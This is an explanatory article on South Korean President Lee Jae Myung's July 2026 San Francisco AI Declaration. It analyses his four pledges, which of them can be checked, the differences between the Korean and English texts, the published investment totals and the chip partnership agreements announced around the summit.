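# President Lee Jae Myung's San Francisco AI Declaration of July 2026

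## What was the San Francisco AI Declaration?

The San Francisco AI Declaration is a speech on artificial intelligence (AI) that South Korean President Lee Jae Myung gave in San Francisco on 24 July 2026. Lee was hosting the San Francisco AI Summit, a gathering of Korean and American technology executives, investors, researchers and startup founders at The Midway, a cultural complex. He promised that South Korea would become an irreplaceable part of the world's AI supply chain, put AI to use faster than any other country, help other countries join the AI market and spread the benefits to everyone.

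Lee took office on 4 June 2025, a little over a year before the declaration. He had won an early election held after his predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, was removed for declaring martial law. At a press conference marking his first anniversary in office, Lee said the government would put public and private resources behind advanced industry in his second year, according to The Korea Times' *Lee vows to secure 'absolute competitiveness' in advanced technologies* (2026).

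In San Francisco four American chief executives sat onstage with Korean business leaders while Lee spoke from the podium, as The Korea Herald described the scene. The best-known people at the summit came from most stages of the AI business:

| Person | Company | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | Designs the leading AI processors |
| Hock Tan | Broadcom | Designs custom AI chips and networking equipment |
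| Sam Altman | OpenAI | Develops ChatGPT |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Develops the AI model Claude |
| Lee Jae-yong | Samsung Electronics | Makes memory chips, and manufactures chips for other companies |
| Chey Tae-won | SK Group | Controls the memory maker SK Hynix and the operator SK Telecom |
| Chung Euisun | Hyundai Motor Group | Makes cars and robots |
| Lee Hae-jin | Naver | Runs South Korea's main search engine and develops AI |

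Choi (2026) reported in *President Lee Jae Myung conducts sales diplomacy in the U.S* that the companies at the event had a combined value of more than 20 quadrillion won, or roughly 13 to 14 trillion US dollars. Lee used the same figure in the speech. It refers to the value of the companies themselves, not to money going to South Korea.

### A speech with the title of a declaration

Lee's Declaration is a speech to business leaders. In the English text on the presidential office's website, *San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2026), he makes promises on South Korea's behalf and invites companies and other countries to take part. Governments often use the word "declaration" for a text that several states negotiate and then sign, but this one has no signatories, and nobody in the audience had to accept anything.

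The Declaration has no legal force. A presidential speech does not make law in South Korea, and no treaty partner could hold a later government to the pledges. Before the trip, a senior official had similarly described the Declaration as an explanation of the country's AI vision, goals and plans, according to *李, 美서 샘 올트먼·젠슨 황 만난다…'샌프란시스코 AI 선언' 발표* (문, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24.

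Some of what Lee mentioned has a firmer basis outside the Declaration. The AI Framework Act, South Korea's general law on AI, has been legally binding since January 2026. Korean and American companies also announced agreements with one another at the summit, but the Declaration neither contains those agreements nor makes them binding.

The speech is titled "San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence" on the presidential office's English page. Most of the press called it the "San Francisco AI Declaration", as did Nguyen (2026) in *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains*, an official news item on the same website. South Korea and other states signed a different San Francisco Declaration in November 2026.

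### From memory chip to AI service

Most of the speech is about the chain of production from memory chips to products people can use, such as chatbots.

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers stored in memory chips. To answer a question, the computer must repeatedly fetch those numbers and do arithmetic with them. The AI processor can do the arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers, so an expensive chip sits idle. The industry addresses this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection that carries far more data each second. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix both make HBM.

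One company usually designs the processor and another makes it. Nvidia designs its processors but owns no chip factories, so it pays a foundry, a business that manufactures chips designed by other companies, to make them. Samsung runs a foundry as well as its memory business.

Data centres then house thousands of these processors and supply the electricity, cooling and network connections to run them day and night. Power is often the tightest limit, so the industry measures large data centres in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use data centres to create their models and run them for customers.

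SK Group and Nvidia presented a plan alongside the summit that covers nearly the whole chain. Cherney and Yang (2026) reported for Reuters that SK Telecom intends to build a 2 GW data centre with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and SK Hynix's HBM4, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. The Korean group would make the memory and run the data centre, and the American company would supply the processors.

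Lee argued that even the most advanced AI model cannot run without a steady supply of chips, and that even the most advanced chip creates new value only if people want AI. This is why his speech about chip factories also has so much about getting Koreans to use AI at work and at home.

Lee attached particular importance to physical AI, meaning AI that operates machines in the real world, such as robots, vehicles and factory equipment. South Korea has many factories where such systems can be tried out.

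Several of the announcements around Lee's visit were memoranda of understanding (MOUs). An MOU is a signed statement of intent that usually doesn't oblige anyone to buy or build anything. Two organisations may sign one as the first step towards a contract, but a contract doesn't always follow.

### From the June megaprojects to the end of the visit

The Declaration grew out of a plan that Lee had announced less than four weeks earlier. On 29 June 2026, at the presidential office in Seoul, he presented three megaprojects, for semiconductors, physical AI and AI data centres, with the chairmen of Samsung Electronics and SK Group beside him. He was already using his slogan, saying that his second year would begin building "an irreplaceable Republic of Korea" (Theresia, 2026, *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*).

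On 22 July, the national security adviser Wi Sung-lac and the policy chief Kim Yong-bum briefed reporters on the coming trip. According to 문's report, Kim said the summit would connect large investments at home with foreign technology and capital, making the megaprojects easier to carry out. Officials also indicated that the company deals might produce some sizeable figures. The Declaration was therefore part of an event whose commercial purpose the government had stated in advance.

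Lee landed in San Francisco on 24 July and went first to a hotel, where he met Amodei, Altman, Huang and Tan one after another. According to Choi, he asked them to invest more in South Korea. He told Amodei that he looked forward to Anthropic's "special attention, investment, and contribution", and Amodei replied that Anthropic was already working closely with Korean memory makers. The Korea Times' *Lee returns from overseas trip with economic security gains, domestic tests ahead* (2026) puts the meetings after the speech. This is probably a mistake in a summary written nine days later, since Choi, The Korea Herald, and Cherney and Yang all place them before it.

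The summit, held later in the day, included the speech and a discussion among the executives. Kim Yong-bum also announced joint projects between Korean and foreign companies, including a semiconductor partnership worth $950 billion according to Nguyen's report.

The American companies had a clear reason to come. Cherney and Yang noted that demand for AI chips was exceeding supply, which was pushing technology companies closer to South Korea's memory makers. Chey, SK's chairman, told the audience that Tan expected Broadcom to need more memory than was available. Chey added that he would not be surprised if Huang soon asked for more than Nvidia's current five-year projection. Chey sells memory and so has an interest in talking up demand, but he was speaking about customers who were at the same event.

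In his closing remarks, Lee compared AI to a "new fire" that humanity had discovered, according to 송 (2026), in *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"*. He also tied economic success to democracy and said South Korea had proved its democratic abilities in the turmoil about two years earlier, a reference to the martial law crisis. The day ended with a dinner for AI leaders at a San Francisco restaurant, pictured in The Korea Times' *Lee meets OpenAI, Nvidia CEOs* (2026).

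Reports differ on how many people attended the summit. Cherney and Yang gave about 150, citing South Korean officials. The presidential office gave a higher figure, which Nguyen reported as "over 230" and The Korea Herald's *San Francisco visit turns Lee’s three flagship megaprojects into global investment* reported as about 230, citing Kim Yong-bum. The lower figure was probably the planned attendance, since officials had used it at the briefing on 22 July, two days before the summit.

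On 25 July, the second and last day of the visit, Lee met Korean residents of San Francisco. He told them that the AI era was "a truly new opportunity for Korea" and that he wanted the country to stay half a step ahead of others after decades of following them. The Korea Times' *Lee says emergence of AI era offers Korea new opportunity* (2026) reported these remarks, which are not in the Declaration.

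He also attended the Silicon Valley Venture Investment Meetup in the city. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, hoping that a few will grow very large, and Lee wanted them to give Korean startups more money and advice. In *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung*, Lee (2026) promised to reform visa rules that keep foreign entrepreneurs out and to combine state funds, pension funds and private capital to support promising startups.

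At the same meeting, the National Pension Service, which runs South Korea's public pension fund, signed MOUs with six American venture firms: Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Khosla Ventures, General Catalyst, New Enterprise Associates and Lightspeed Venture Partners. Reuters ranks the fund as the world's third largest pension fund, so even a small shift in its investments could matter to a venture firm. The six firms together manage about $300 billion according to *Government Strengthens Investment Cooperation With Silicon Valley VCs... Supports K-Startups' Global Expansion* (Jung, 2026), or $313 billion according to *국민연금, 실리콘밸리 대표 벤처캐피털 6개사와 투자협력 MOU* (배, 2026). The firms already manage this money for all their investors, and the MOUs did not commit it to South Korea.

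The two sides agreed on fairly little. 김 and 김 (2026) quoted the main terms in *靑 "국민연금, 실리콘밸리 VC 6개사와 MOU…장기적 파트너십 구축 목표"*. The pension service and the firms made a long-term partnership their shared goal. The firms said they would work more closely with South Korea's technology sector and make it easier to reach investment opportunities based on innovation. The terms include no sum or deadline, and they don't specify which way the money would go. The wording would fit American firms putting more into Korean startups, which is what Lee asked for, but it would equally fit the pension service putting Korean savings into American venture funds.

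### The rest of the tour

San Francisco was the first stop on an 11-day trip, the longest of Lee's presidency so far. According to the schedule in The Korea Times (2026), he was to make a state visit to Brazil from 26 to 29 July, then visit Chile on the 30th and Argentina on the 31st, holding a summit with each country's president. He stopped in Frankfurt on 2 August and was due home the next day.

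In South America, Brazil agreed to cooperate more closely on strategic minerals such as rare earths, Chile agreed to do so on lithium and copper, and Argentina signed an MOU on critical minerals. In a Carnegie Endowment commentary, *Why Korea's President Skipped Washington for Silicon Valley and Brasília*, Draudt-Véjares (2026) argues that the two halves of the trip belong together because Lee was seeking both the minerals the computing industry depends on and technology partners within it. She also points out that no South Korean president in two decades had visited American soil without meeting the American president.

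Chanlett-Avery and Lee, writing for the Asia Society, put more weight on Washington's role. They see the South Korean government keeping its alliance with the United States steady while building up other relationships as a hedge against an unpredictable Trump administration. The two readings are compatible, and the mineral agreements fit both. Draudt-Véjares adds that the tour does not prove that the strategy will succeed.

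## What did Lee say, and which promises can be checked?

Lee opened by comparing South Korea with San Francisco, where he was speaking. The city rebuilt itself after the 1906 earthquake, he said, and South Korea rose from one of the world's poorest countries after the Korean War to a power in information technology. He also gave the examples of Samsung Electronics, which entered the chip business late and came to lead the memory market, and SK Hynix, which took first place in HBM and recently listed on the Nasdaq.

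Lee made an argument about what AI needs and four pledges about what South Korea would do. Near the end, he asked the executives to act as bridges between countries, like the Golden Gate Bridge, and he finished with a line from the theme song of the sitcom *Friends* about being there for each other.

### The argument

Lee started by saying that better algorithms are no longer enough to make a country competitive in AI. He said a country also needs more computing power, a stable energy supply, large amounts of data it can combine, and the ability to quickly apply all of this in industry and daily life.

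Lee described technology, production capacity, data, energy, markets and talent as parts of "a single vast supply chain" because they depend on one another. AI models need chips, for example, and chipmakers need customers. He said one of the main challenges of the AI era is building a resilient chain, one that keeps working when something goes wrong.

He then asked three questions. How can AI move quickly into industry and everyday life and create new markets there? How can every nation take part in the AI market? And how can people make sure that AI follows human-centred values and that its benefits are fairly shared? Lee said that "fierce competition alone" would not solve these problems and that countries should pool their strengths. His first pledge deals with the supply chain, and the other three address these questions in order.

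Lee's argument has a gap, because countries may well need partners without needing South Korea in particular. To show that they need South Korea, he relied on its strength in memory chips, which he stated but did not argue for. He also did not say that no country could build the whole chain by itself, although his call for cooperation makes most sense if that is true.

Lee also described the same supply chain as both "resilient" and "irreplaceable", which are in some tension. A company that wants a resilient supply usually looks for several suppliers, so it can switch if one fails. If nobody can replace South Korea, a serious crisis there would hurt every customer at once. Lee's answer was to spread chip production across several parts of the country. This would help if a fire or a power failure stopped one site, but much less if a war or a blockade affected the whole country.

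### The four pledges

Lee first pledged that South Korea would become "an irreplaceable pillar of the global AI supply chain". It would be a trusted place to manufacture AI chips, and it would help ensure that companies everywhere could build AI infrastructure "under any circumstances". He pointed to the June investment plan and to a network of production sites in the Seoul area and the provinces. He called this network a safeguard for the nation and a responsible investment against future global shortages. He also promised an AI hub connecting data centres with physical AI.

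Two days earlier, a senior official told reporters that South Korea would supply memory and AI chips whatever happened, according to 문. Lee's English text contains a weaker promise, to help ensure the supply. Lee gave no quantities or prices, and he didn't say who would get chips first in a shortage. The government could not easily decide these things, because Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix choose their own customers.

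Lee's second pledge was that South Korea would become the nation that uses AI "most rapidly and effectively". He said it had strong manufacturing, good digital infrastructure, and the companies and citizens fastest to embrace new technology. He offered the country as a test bed where developers could try AI in working factories, cities and logistics centres instead of laboratories.

Lee expected a feedback loop in which AI running in a factory produces data, developers use the data to make the AI better and more reliable, and the improved AI makes the factory more productive. The loop depends on developers getting the data, but Lee did not say who would own the data or whether a foreign company could use it outside South Korea. Those terms would be among the most important in the offer for the American executives on the stage.

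He also announced that the government would launch AI for All toward the end of the year, a project to bring AI into daily life and public services for all 50 million citizens. He presented the project to the executives as a source of demand and invited them to invest in South Korea.

Third, Lee promised to make South Korea a hub that helps the AI market grow worldwide. He wanted "horizontal partnerships", meaning cooperation between equals, with both developing and technologically advanced countries. He said support for poorer countries should not only narrow the gap in access to AI but also train people and lead to new services and markets.

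Lee named one existing programme, the Global AI Hub, which the government is developing with international organisations. He also said South Korea would help other countries develop AI suited to their languages, cultures and industries. Both efforts would benefit those countries and create more customers for Korean chips.

The fourth pledge, on human-centred AI, was to make AI more responsible and turn its advances into opportunities for everyone. Lee mentioned the AI Framework Act and offered to share South Korea's efforts to put safe and trustworthy AI into practice. He said the country was considering a new way of distributing AI's benefits, but admitted that no country had a complete answer yet.

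Lee called the goal the "AI Universal Basic Society". Every citizen there would have firmer rights to things such as education and healthcare. Small companies, the owners of very small businesses and vulnerable people would not fall behind. Lee did not propose a tax, a payment or a fund to achieve this.

### Which commitments can anyone check?

The four pledges contain about 13 separate commitments. Lee seldom named who would carry them out and never said how to judge them, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from his wording.

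| Pledge | Commitment in the English text | Number or date | Who would have to deliver it | What would count as delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | Be a "trusted manufacturing base for AI semiconductors" | None | Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and other chipmakers | Foreign customers keep receiving Korean chips during a serious disruption |
| Supply | Build a "multi-hub production network" | None, apart from the June plan | Chipmakers, with national and local government | New factories outside the Seoul area make chips in large quantities |
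| Supply | Establish a "world-class AI hub" | None | Data centre operators, makers of robots and machinery, government | Large data centres open and run physical AI in real workplaces |
| Use | Become the nation that "deploys AI most rapidly" | None | Employers and public bodies | South Korea comes first on a recognised measure of adoption |
| Use | Become a "global AI test bed and production platform" | None | Manufacturers, cities and logistics companies | Developers test AI at Korean sites and then put it to wider use |
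| Use | Launch "AI for All" | 50 million citizens; toward the end of 2026 | The government and the companies it selects | The public can use the service by 31 December 2026 |
| Spread abroad | Build "horizontal partnerships with various nations" | None | The government and its foreign partners | Joint projects begin, including some with developing countries |
| Spread abroad | Advance the Global AI Hub | None | The government and international organisations | The hub has members, a budget and working programmes |
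| Spread abroad | Help make AI suited to other countries' languages, cultures and industries | None | Korean AI companies and foreign partners | People in another country use such a system |
| Human-centred AI | Share South Korea's efforts on safe AI with the world | None; the law dates from before the speech | The government | The government publishes what it learns from applying the law |
| Human-centred AI | Deliberate on "a new model of distribution" | None | The government | The government publishes a model, although Lee promised only to consider one |
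| Human-centred AI | Build the AI Universal Basic Society | Every citizen; no date | The government and the National Assembly | New laws or budgets strengthen specific rights |
| Human-centred AI | Help the idea "take root in the international community" | None | The government, through diplomacy | Another state or an international body adopts it |

AI for All is the only commitment with a future date. The other dates Lee gave were for past events, the investment plan in June and the AI law in January. The only investment total he gave, 4,700 trillion won, was the size of the June plan, so it was not a new target.

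The project predated the San Francisco declaration, so at most its launch date could have been new there. Financial News' *Gukjeongwi Begins to Materialize AI National Agenda Planning and Policy Vision* (2025) reports that a committee planning the new government's agenda was already working on a national blueprint for the project in July 2025. The Asia Business Daily's *'UN General Assembly Speech' President Lee* reports that Lee also used the phrase "AI for all" at the UN General Assembly that year, saying he wanted it to become the "new normal" of the international community.

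Much of the rest was existing policy too. In February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee, which leads the government's work on AI, set out a three-year plan in *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026). Its 12 areas included AI in industry, AI in public services, the AI Basic Society and a global AI initiative, which cover most of Lee's last three pledges. The first pledge came from the June megaprojects. The slogan was older than the megaprojects, since the presidential office had put "irreplaceable Republic of Korea" at the head of *Opening Remarks by President Lee Jae Myung at the Press Conference* (Lee, 2026) on 8 June.

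In his speech to the American executives, Lee did not mention the February plan's well-known goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. He spoke of partnership instead, which suited an audience he was asking for investment.

The date for AI for All is imprecise. In the official English, Lee said the government would "launch" the project "toward the end of this year", and The Korea Herald reported a launch "by the end of this year". But 채석원 (2026), in *이재명 대통령 '샌프란시스코 AI 선언' 발표*, wrote that the government would pursue the project in earnest *from* the end of the year. On that reading, a first stage in late December would fulfil the promise, and most of the work could come later.

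People also disagree about what has to launch. In *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, Haggard (2026) expected every resident to have a free chatbot without usage limits and an AI agent for public services before the end of the year, both running on Korean models. Haggard is a visiting fellow at KEI, an American institute that studies Korea, and wrote at least a month after the speech. Lee had promised none of these features in San Francisco. A more limited service could therefore fulfil the Declaration but disappoint people who had read about the later plans.

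Haggard also points out that a government can provide access by its own decision, by choosing the operators, giving them processors and opening the service. This makes AI for All easier to deliver than the supply pledge, which depends on private factories, or the pledges about other countries, which need foreign governments to agree. A successful launch would not show whether people benefit from the service.

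It would be hard to show that most of the other commitments had been broken. There is no agreed point at which a country becomes a "hub" or a "reliable partner". Being the fastest to deploy AI is easier to test in principle, but Lee didn't choose a measure. Different countries could rank first for the share of people who use chatbots, the share of companies that use AI and the number of AI-controlled machines in factories.

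### Differences between the Korean and the English

The English text, which the presidential office published on the day of the speech, shows signs of haste, such as the misspelling "unveild". Most of its differences from the Korean text are small, but a few affect what Lee appears to have promised.

Where the English has "pillar", 송 quoted Lee as saying "core country" (핵심 국가). The English is a little grander, because a building can collapse if it loses a pillar, while a supply chain may have several core countries. In the Korean quotations, though, Lee had already called South Korea a core country leading the global AI ecosystem, where the English text has only "a pivotal role". If Lee thought the country already had this status, the new part of his pledge was the word "irreplaceable".

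The Korean grammar leaves some doubt about whether "irreplaceable" describes the supply chain or the country. Nguyen, on the presidential office's website, applied it to the supply chain, writing of "a core nation in an 'irreplaceable' global AI supply chain". The Korea Herald applied it to the country, as did the headline of Choi's *President Lee unveils 'San Francisco AI Declaration' in the U.S* (2026). The opening of The Korea Times' *Lee declares vision to make Korea leader in AI supply chain* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by calling South Korea "a key global player". Lee almost certainly meant the country, since he told Korean residents the next day that he wanted to make South Korea irreplaceable.

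The fourth pledge changed more in translation. Lee's Korean term, AI 기본사회, means "AI Basic Society", and The Korea Herald translated it that way. The official translators added "Universal". The addition has some basis, because Lee said the society would include every citizen, but it may remind English readers of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, which Lee did not promise in the Declaration.

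The English text also gives the wrong date for the passage of the AI Framework Act. In it, Lee says that South Korea "enacted" the law last January, but in 송's quotation he said that the country put it into force (시행했다) then. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024, about five months before Lee took office, and the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) said at the time that it would take effect after a one-year grace period. Someone who read only the English might think that parliament passed the law under Lee.

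The English and Korean versions also differ slightly on the new way of sharing AI's benefits. In English, South Korea is "actively deliberating" on it, which sounds like an official process with meetings and proposals. The Korean verb (고민하고 있다), as quoted by 임경구 (2026) in *李대통령 "한국은 글로벌 AI 허브…새로운 AI 혜택 분배모델 고민"*, means only that the country is thinking hard about it, which is a good reason not to expect a finished policy soon.

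"AI for All" also refers to two things in the English text. In Korean, 채석원 calls the project for South Korea's citizens 모두의 AI ("everyone's AI") and the vision behind the Global AI Hub 모두를 위한 AI ("AI for everyone"). Only the domestic project has a launch date.

### The closing remarks and the "new fire"

Lee compared AI to a "new fire" in his closing remarks, but the comparison is not in the official text of the Declaration. According to 송, Lee then said that people have to respond to situations they cannot avoid, and that South Korea had been very good at this.

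He supported the point with South Korea's history. Less than a century after colonial rule, he said, the country had rebuilt from the destruction of war, industrialised quickly and become one of the world's most exemplary democracies. He had told a similar story at the start of the Declaration, but without mentioning democracy.

Lee linked the economy to democracy, arguing that both need to be rational, transparent, fair and predictable. Predictability matters to companies deciding whether to build in South Korea, because a chip factory or data centre takes years to pay for itself and a sudden change in the rules could ruin the investment.

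His evidence, the martial law crisis, is partly convincing. The country's institutions worked under pressure, but an investor could also notice that a president had tried to impose martial law at all.

Lee ended by telling the executives that South Korea had spent its history catching up with advanced countries and now wanted to go one step ahead and become a model for everyone. He said a golden age of AI was beginning, asked for their cooperation, and promised they would not be disappointed.

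### What Lee told Korean residents

Lee compared AI to fire again on 25 July, at the hotel lunch for Korean residents where he called the AI era a new opportunity for the country. He said that just as the discovery of fire began a new period of history, a time was coming when people could not live without AI.

He also explained "irreplaceable" more bluntly, saying he wanted other countries to think that "nothing can be done without Korea", according to The Korea Times. Choi (2026) reported in *President Lee Holds Meeting with Korean Residents in the U.S* that Lee said South Korea has two semiconductor plants and global industry would not function without them. He was probably referring to Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, which have more than two factories between them.

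Lee expected physical AI and many other new industries to follow semiconductors, and he wanted South Korea to be indispensable to them. He said the government had to prepare for this at the national level, and that its decision to focus on advanced technology and AI had made a large difference in only about a year.

He also spoke again about democracy, calling it "a core element of industrial and economic development" in a high-tech society. At the summit he had used this point to reassure investors, but here he presented it as a source of national pride. He told the residents that Koreans abroad want a homeland they can be proud of, and he asked them to help build a country where the next generation would live better than their own.

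Lee gave his two audiences rather different accounts of South Korea's place in the world. He told the executives that it would be a steadfast partner and share the benefits of AI, and he told the residents that others could not manage without it. Both can be true, but an irreplaceable country has more power over its partners than the Declaration's phrase "horizontal partnerships" suggests.

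## How much money stood behind the speech, and how firm was it?

In San Francisco, Lee referred to the June investment plan, which he put at about 4,700 trillion won (roughly $3 trillion), and to what he called "a major AI investment initiative" by Korean and multinational companies. He gave no total for the initiative, but his policy chief, Kim Yong-bum, told reporters the next day that the chip agreements alone were worth $950 billion over five years.

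Korean companies plan to spend the 4,700 trillion won mostly on factories and data centres in Korea. Most of the $950 billion is money that foreign customers may pay Korean companies for chips. Adding the two figures would count some money twice, because the chipmakers would use their customers' payments to build the factories.

### What the three megaprojects would build

The semiconductor project would create a second chipmaking centre in the country's southwest, far from the existing plants around Seoul. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix would each build two memory plants there, for a combined 800 trillion won. Samsung's chairman named the city of Gwangju as the leading candidate for its site, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung, SK hynix pledge $519 bil. for southwestern chip hub*. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, did not name a location.

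The companies would spend another 81 trillion won on HBM plants in the central Chungcheong region, while the southeast would concentrate on materials, parts and equipment. The four southwestern plants would cost more than the government's annual budget, which Bae (2026) put at about 728 trillion won in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*.

SK Group, Naver and GS Group would spend about 550 trillion won on a first phase of AI data centres with 8.4 GW of capacity, mainly outside the capital region. Total capacity would reach 18.4 GW by 2035, about the output of 18 large nuclear reactors, at a cost of more than 1,000 trillion won.

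SK Telecom plans to build up to 15 GW, about four-fifths of the national target. It estimated in its announcement that a typical 1 GW data centre costs about 70 trillion won, partly because memory has become expensive. At that price, the full 15 GW would cost about 1,050 trillion won.

The dates for the first phase are hard to reconcile. Bae reported that the investment would run through 2029, but Reuters reported a target of starting construction by the first half of 2028. SK Telecom expects to open its first 5 GW in stages from 2029. If work starts as late as 2028, much of the 8.4 GW will probably be unfinished at the end of 2029.

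The plans for physical AI come with less money and more targets. The government wants South Korea to lead the world in the field by 2030 and to have humanoid robots for ten industries on the market in 2028. It also wants to deploy more than 1,000 industrial robots a year and train 10,000 specialists over five years. Hyundai Motor Group would build a robot factory and a cluster of parts makers at Saemangeum on the west coast, and Samsung plans a humanoid robot production line in the southeastern city of Gumi.

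### Why the published totals differ

Someone who read about the megaprojects in three places could have come away with three very different totals.

| Total | Where it appeared | What it seems to include | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,700 trillion won (roughly $3 trillion) | Lee's speech | All the domestic investment plans of Samsung and SK, plus smaller sums from other companies | Up to 2040 |
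| 1,558 trillion won (about $1 trillion) | The presidential office's website | New projects in three regions outside the Seoul area | Through 2029 for the data centres; no end date for the southwestern chip plants |
| More than $576 billion | Reuters, on the day of the speech | Probably only the new chip plants in the southwest and Chungcheong | None given |

Lee did not break down his figure, but the companies' own numbers come close to it. Samsung expected to invest about 2,450 trillion won in South Korea between 2026 and 2040, according to its *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), a regulatory filing from the day of the June announcement. Reuters reported that SK had long-term plans worth about 1,100 trillion won for semiconductors and about 1,000 trillion for data centres. These plans total about 4,550 trillion won. The remaining 150 trillion in Lee's figure presumably comes from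 companies such as GS, Naver and Hyundai.

News reports disagree on SK's total. The Korea Times reported 1,100 trillion won *including* the data centres, half of Reuters' figure. Reuters is more likely to be right, since SK Telecom's 15 GW alone would cost about 1,000 trillion won, and Lee's 4,700 trillion is hard to reach with the lower figure. Chey also said that SK would invest an average of more than 100 trillion won a year over the next ten years, which may have caused the confusion.

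Theresia put the total cost of turning three provincial regions into centres of advanced industry at 1,558 trillion won. The southwestern chip plants, the HBM plants and the first phase of data centres account for 1,431 trillion of it. Theresia did not itemise the other 127 trillion, which may cover physical AI and the suppliers in the southeast.

Cherney and Yang put the whole strategy at more than $576 billion, but that figure probably covers only part of it. The closest match among the published parts is the chip plants in the southwest and Chungcheong, which total 881 trillion won, or about $571 billion at the exchange rate Reuters used in June.

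The day after the speech, The Korea Times gave another total, "over 4,000 trillion won", which is probably a cautious version of Lee's number. Lee chose the largest of these totals for his American audience and did not mention that the spending would be spread over as many as 15 years.

### How much of the plan was new?

About half of the 4,700 trillion won would go to chip sites that the companies had already built or planned. Samsung set aside 1,650 trillion won for its existing chip complexes and for Yongin, a city south of Seoul where both chipmakers had begun large projects before June. SK's semiconductor plans include 400 trillion won for the southwest, which leaves about 700 trillion for Yongin, its plants in Cheongju and other chip projects.

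These sums also explain most of the gap between Lee's total and the one on his office's website:

| Part of the 4,700 trillion won that the 1,558 trillion seems to leave out | Approximate sum |
|---|---|
| Samsung's existing chip complexes and Yongin | 1,650 trillion won |
| SK's chip projects outside the southwest | 700 trillion won |
| Data centres after the first phase | 450 trillion won |
| Samsung's other businesses, such as phones and displays | 350 trillion won |
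| Total | 3,150 trillion won |

The actual gap is 3,142 trillion won. The close match is partly luck, because the companies rounded their figures heavily and a few projects may belong in both totals.

An existing site can still get new money. SK Hynix now plans to finish its fourth Yongin plant by 2033 instead of 2045, and Caixin Global, in a machine-generated summary of its own article, reported that Samsung had moved the completion of its Yongin complex forward by seven years to 2040. Finishing a factory earlier gives customers more chips in the 2030s, which matters if the shortage lasts, but it doesn't give the country an additional factory.

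Planning for the data-centre project also began before the speech. SK and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced their data centre in the southeastern city of Ulsan in June 2025, and SK Telecom presented a plan to expand it beyond 1 GW that November.

### Who would pay, and could they change their minds?

Companies would pay for nearly all of it. The government's main pledge for semiconductors was a little over 30 trillion won across 15 years for next-generation chips, or about 2 trillion won a year. Samsung alone plans to invest an average of 163 trillion won a year. The state would contribute more by providing sites, electricity and water, and by issuing permits faster.

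The companies left themselves free to change their plans. Samsung described its figures as a guideline based on current market conditions and "subject to change", and it left the date of board approval blank. SK Hynix will build in the southwest in stages, depending on demand and its board's decisions. SK Telecom was still considering how to pay for its data centres and hoped for money from foreign technology companies. Theresia's statement that the data-centre companies had "collectively invested" 550 trillion won was therefore premature.

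The southwestern plants are probably the least certain part of the chip plan. *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (Kim, 2026), an Associated Press report, says that neither company gave a completion date. Chey noted that SK Hynix took nine years to establish its main cluster near Seoul. According to the Caixin summary, Lee's chief of staff wanted the plants finished within the current presidential term, which ends in 2030. To meet that deadline, the companies would have to build more than twice as fast as SK Hynix did, and critics already question the southwest's supply of power and water.

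The chipmakers can afford the June plan if the memory boom continues, but they would almost certainly cut it back if the boom ended soon. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Four such quarters would pay for more than three years of the investment Chey promised for the whole group. But that profit was more than seven times as high as a year earlier. At the earlier rate, SK Hynix would earn about 45 trillion won a year, less than half of what the group intends to spend each year.

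### The $950 billion in chip deals

Kim's total has two parts: $200 billion between Samsung and Broadcom, and $750 billion between SK Group and several American companies.

Samsung and Broadcom signed an MOU covering memory chips and foundry work. Samsung would make Broadcom's next communications chips with its most advanced manufacturing process, and the two would work together on new kinds of HBM. The companies expected the collaboration to be worth more than $200 billion through 2030, according to TelecomTV's *Samsung Electronics and Broadcom expand strategic collaboration across memory and foundry tech*.

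The headlines made Samsung's deal with Broadcom sound more settled than it was. In *Samsung Elec wins $200 billion Broadcom AI chip partnership, boosting foundry push*, Yang reported that the companies had signed an MOU. 조 (2026), in *삼성전자, 美브로드컴과 '5년간 2천억불 규모' 메모리·파운드리 협력*, more cautiously described them as having entered talks on contracts. Yang also mentioned an actual contract that Samsung won in 2025 to make chips for Tesla, worth $16.5 billion, or about a twelfth of the Broadcom estimate.

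The Asia Business Daily's *SK to Launch USD 750 Billion AI Infrastructure Partnership* lists several partners covered by SK's $750 billion. Nvidia accounts for more than $500 billion. Microsoft would buy server memory over a long period, Anthropic signed an MOU on data centres, and AWS held talks on expanding its work with SK. The article lists no agreement with OpenAI, although Chey said at the summit that OpenAI had urged SK to supply it with chips directly.

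Yi (2026) confirmed in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain* that the Nvidia package is part of the $750 billion, so adding it to that total would count it twice. The package also covers more than chips. NVIDIA (2026) announced that the two sides had signed letters of intent for a partnership ranging from data centre construction to memory supply, but did not break down the sum by activity.

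At SK Telecom's price of 70 trillion won per gigawatt, the planned 2 GW data centre would cost roughly 140 trillion won, or just under $100 billion at the exchange rate Kim used. If the package includes that whole cost, about $400 billion would be left for memory.

SK Telecom would spend much of the money for the data centre on Nvidia's processors, so some of the "$950 billion" may be Korean spending on American chips.

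### Was it an investment?

Lee called the companies' plans an investment initiative, but Kim told reporters at his briefing that the chip agreements were "not an investment." The Korea Herald quoted him describing them as advance orders, in which customers promised to buy more memory if the Korean companies produced it.

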